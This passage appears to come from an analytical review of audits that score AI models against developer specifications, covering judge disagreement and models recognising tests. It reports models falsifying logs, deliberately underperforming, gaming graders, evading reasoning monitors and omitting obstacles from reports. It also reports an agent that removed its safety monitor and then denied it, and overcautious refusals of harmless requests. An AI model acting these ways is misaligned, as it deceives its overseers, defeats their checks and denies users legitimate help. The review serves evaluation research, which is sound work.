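| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all fail, the document is probably flawed, since at least one of them should satisfy a clear and consistent specification. They therefore treat the rise from 1.1% to 5.1% as evidence that disagreement exposes flaws in the Spec.

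Failures of every kind were more common on the divisive requests, which is a simpler explanation for most of this rise. Among requests where at least one model failed, all five failed on 4.6% in the random sample and 6.2% in the set that divided OpenAI's models. Chance could easily produce a gap this small in samples of this size. Disagreement between models is a good way to find requests on which they break the Spec, but the table is weaker evidence that the Spec causes those failures.

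The individual cases are more persuasive. In one, the Spec's instruction to assume users have good intentions favoured giving information that its safety rules seemed to forbid, so the judges could fault a model whether it answered or refused. In another, a user asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One model emphasised fairness and another the market, and the judges found that neither took an objective point of view. The Spec doesn't settle what an objective answer to that question would be.

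Five models can also agree with each other while all violating the specification. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the judges considered a breach of the rule that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues add that in one of the Spec's examples, the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. But such a plan needn't make false claims about health, so the comparison doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

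All five models also received passing compliance scores on a request for instructions for building self-defence tools. Each refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The compliance score doesn't reflect this difference, which is important for someone in danger.

### Scoring models against their developers' documents

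*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a minimum standard that a company's model should satisfy the company's own specification when another copy of that model is the judge. The paper calls this three-way consistency, because the specification, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts must all be consistent. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version of the Spec, it announced that it had started collecting its own prompts to test each principle, but Ahmed and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on what companies chose to disclose.

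The researchers divided three documents into separate statements and used GPT-4.1 to generate prompts that tested each statement. They kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in total, and gave them to 16 models from six developers.

| Developer | Document | Statements | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's 2023 constitution | 49 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, April 2025 | 46 | 75.9% |
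| Google | rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot | 23 | 64% |

These scores can't be used to rank the companies' training, because each company had a different document, set of prompts and judge. A broad statement about being harmless may be easier to satisfy than a detailed one about how to phrase a refusal. Google's low score might only mean that Google never trained Gemini to follow Sparrow's rules. The scores also can't be used to estimate how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. They used GPT-4.1's answers to guide that choice, which may have made the test harder for GPT-4.1 than for other models.

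Ahmed and colleagues also scored every model against every document. Overall, Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec better than OpenAI's own models did. A high score therefore doesn't show which specification a model was trained to follow, as OpenAI's experiment with trait training also suggested.

However, Claude models did badly on the statement about refusals, while GPT models did well. Under the Spec, refusals were supposed to be about one sentence long and never preachy, but Claude's were often long and sometimes sounded judgemental. OpenAI has since retired much of its detailed style guidance, so the same answers might score differently against the 2026 text.

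The wording of a question can affect which value a model seems to prefer. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes a more recent audit of 27 models from six families. The researchers gave each model ten scenarios in 21 wordings each, with the options presented in both orders, and counted a response only if the model chose the same principle in both orders. Consistency ranged from 0.50 for an early Llama 3 model, the score expected from choosing at random between two options, to 0.97 for a Claude Opus model.

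The earlier stress test gave each model a single score per value and request, so some of the apparent disagreement between two models might be variation that either model would show if researchers reworded the request. This is less of a concern for a model as consistent as Claude Opus.

### Whether disagreement comes from the document, the method or the grader

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each assessed 5,000 answers. On average, two judges agreed on about 72% of the answers. Given how often they found fault, they would have agreed on 52% by chance. Correcting for chance in the same way as for models' errors gives (72 − 52) / (100 − 52), or about 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

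Some of the disagreement came from strictness. Claude found a problem in 48.1% of the answers and o3 in 35.5%. But the two judges disagreed on 32.5%, so Claude alone must have objected to about 22.5% and o3 alone to about 10%. If Claude had only been stricter, o3 would never have objected to an answer that Claude accepted. The judges were applying different readings of the rules, as three cases illustrate:

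- **A science curriculum.** A parent wanted to teach science at home without evolution or climate change. The answer was accurate about the topics it covered. The judge o3 accepted it, but Claude thought that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual.
- **A loan algorithm.** A user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the model gave an invented example for teaching purposes. Claude accepted this, while o3 objected that the answer contained financial advice without a disclaimer.
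- **A family history.** A model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini thought the refusal was the kind of polite pushback the Spec permits. Claude thought the Spec allowed users to transform material that belonged to them.

Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most reflected different interpretations rather than mistakes by the judges. Reasonable people could take either side in all three, which suggests that the document is vague.

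Judges can agree and still be wrong. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, models were supposed to help prevent imminent harm, but also to admit their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges in Ahmed and colleagues' audit marked them down for being too specific, although CPR can save a life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this both to the rule's wording and to judges that followed the wording over the rule's purpose. A developer who used these verdicts as rewards would train models to give less help in an emergency.

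A developer can partly separate the possible causes by rewording a rule and having the same judges assess the same answers again. If the judges now agree, the original wording was probably the problem, as it seems to have been for several of the constitutional rules that He and colleagues revised. The developer can also check for a faulty judge by testing it on answers that people have already assessed carefully. The training method becomes a plausible explanation only if competent judges agree on what the rule requires and the models still behave differently. Even then, the models' size or training data may explain the difference instead.

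### When a model recognises a test

All these scores reflect ordinary use only if models behave the same way in tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they do. Metagaming means reasoning about grading or monitoring that the task doesn't mention. It includes recognising an alignment test and more general reasoning about what a hidden grader might check.

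The researchers followed o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and included no alignment tasks. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers then compared the model from the end of this stage with the released model, which had also gone through safety training.

| Test | Metagaming before → after | Misconduct before → after |
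|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test of ability | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means the model learned to act well for the intended reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. If it is still working out what graders want, its fidelity score is weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

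More recent models still show these signs. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most alignment tests. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work.

Equal scores can hide a decline if the newer model recognises more tests. Suppose a model follows its specification 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 60% of tests, its score is

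0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 90% = 95.4%

If a model recognises 60% of tests, and behaves well in 99% of those and 90% of the others, it scores 95.4%. An otherwise identical successor that recognises 90% of tests scores 98.1%, although users who never make it suspect a test would see no improvement. If the successor also scores 95.4%, and still behaves well in 99% of the tests it recognises, its rate in the others must have fallen from 90% to 63%. Mowshowitz similarly suspects that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

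Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test, although the example assumes they do. In the second row of the table, metagaming and misconduct rose together, because the model had learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for it. Signs that a model recognises a test make its fidelity score less reliable, but they don't show whether the score is too high or too low.

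OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming from oversight gaming, in which a model acts on its thoughts about grading in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

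According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Researchers mostly detect test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so the lower rate could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

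More realistic tests should help. The Korean news site Digital Today reported that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests with a probability of 99.72%, and that Deployment Simulation, a new method that recreates real conditions of use, sharply lowered this figure. The method also predicted the risk from most kinds of misbehaviour well. Only "calculator hacking" differed by a factor of ten or more between the simulation and actual use.

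The Model Spec now requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. A model that followed this rule would cause no more damage in deployment than in a test it had recognised. But a developer who uses only tests that the model recognises can't confirm that it follows the rule.

### What these observations can't show about training methods

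The audits can't show that one company's training method makes models follow their specifications more closely than another's. Some differences between released models don't come from training. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan, while Claude 4 Sonnet answered it. They attribute the refusal to a separate safety filter on Opus, so the difference is little evidence of how Anthropic trained either model.

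Comparing models from one company removes only some of the differences between them. In another case, a user asked for code that used "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust. Larger models refused, apparently because of the word, while smaller ones treated the request as harmless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger models had received more safety training. If so, the models differed in both size and amount of safety training, and neither difference necessarily involves a different training method.

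The audits also can't show whether two models share an objective, because no audit changed the models' beliefs or incentives to test which aims explained the answers.

A single released model can at least show that its training didn't reliably produce some required behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports an incident that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an OpenAI agent removed a monitor meant to keep it safe and later denied it. The incident shows that OpenAI's safeguards hadn't prevented such behaviour, but not how common it is or which part of the training failed.

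Outsiders can learn more when a developer changes one model and explains what it did. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users more, even though OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited flattery. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals. If that explanation is right, a change in the training signal moved the model away from the specification. OpenAI could check by repeating the update with the signals weighted differently, but people who had access only to the released model could not.
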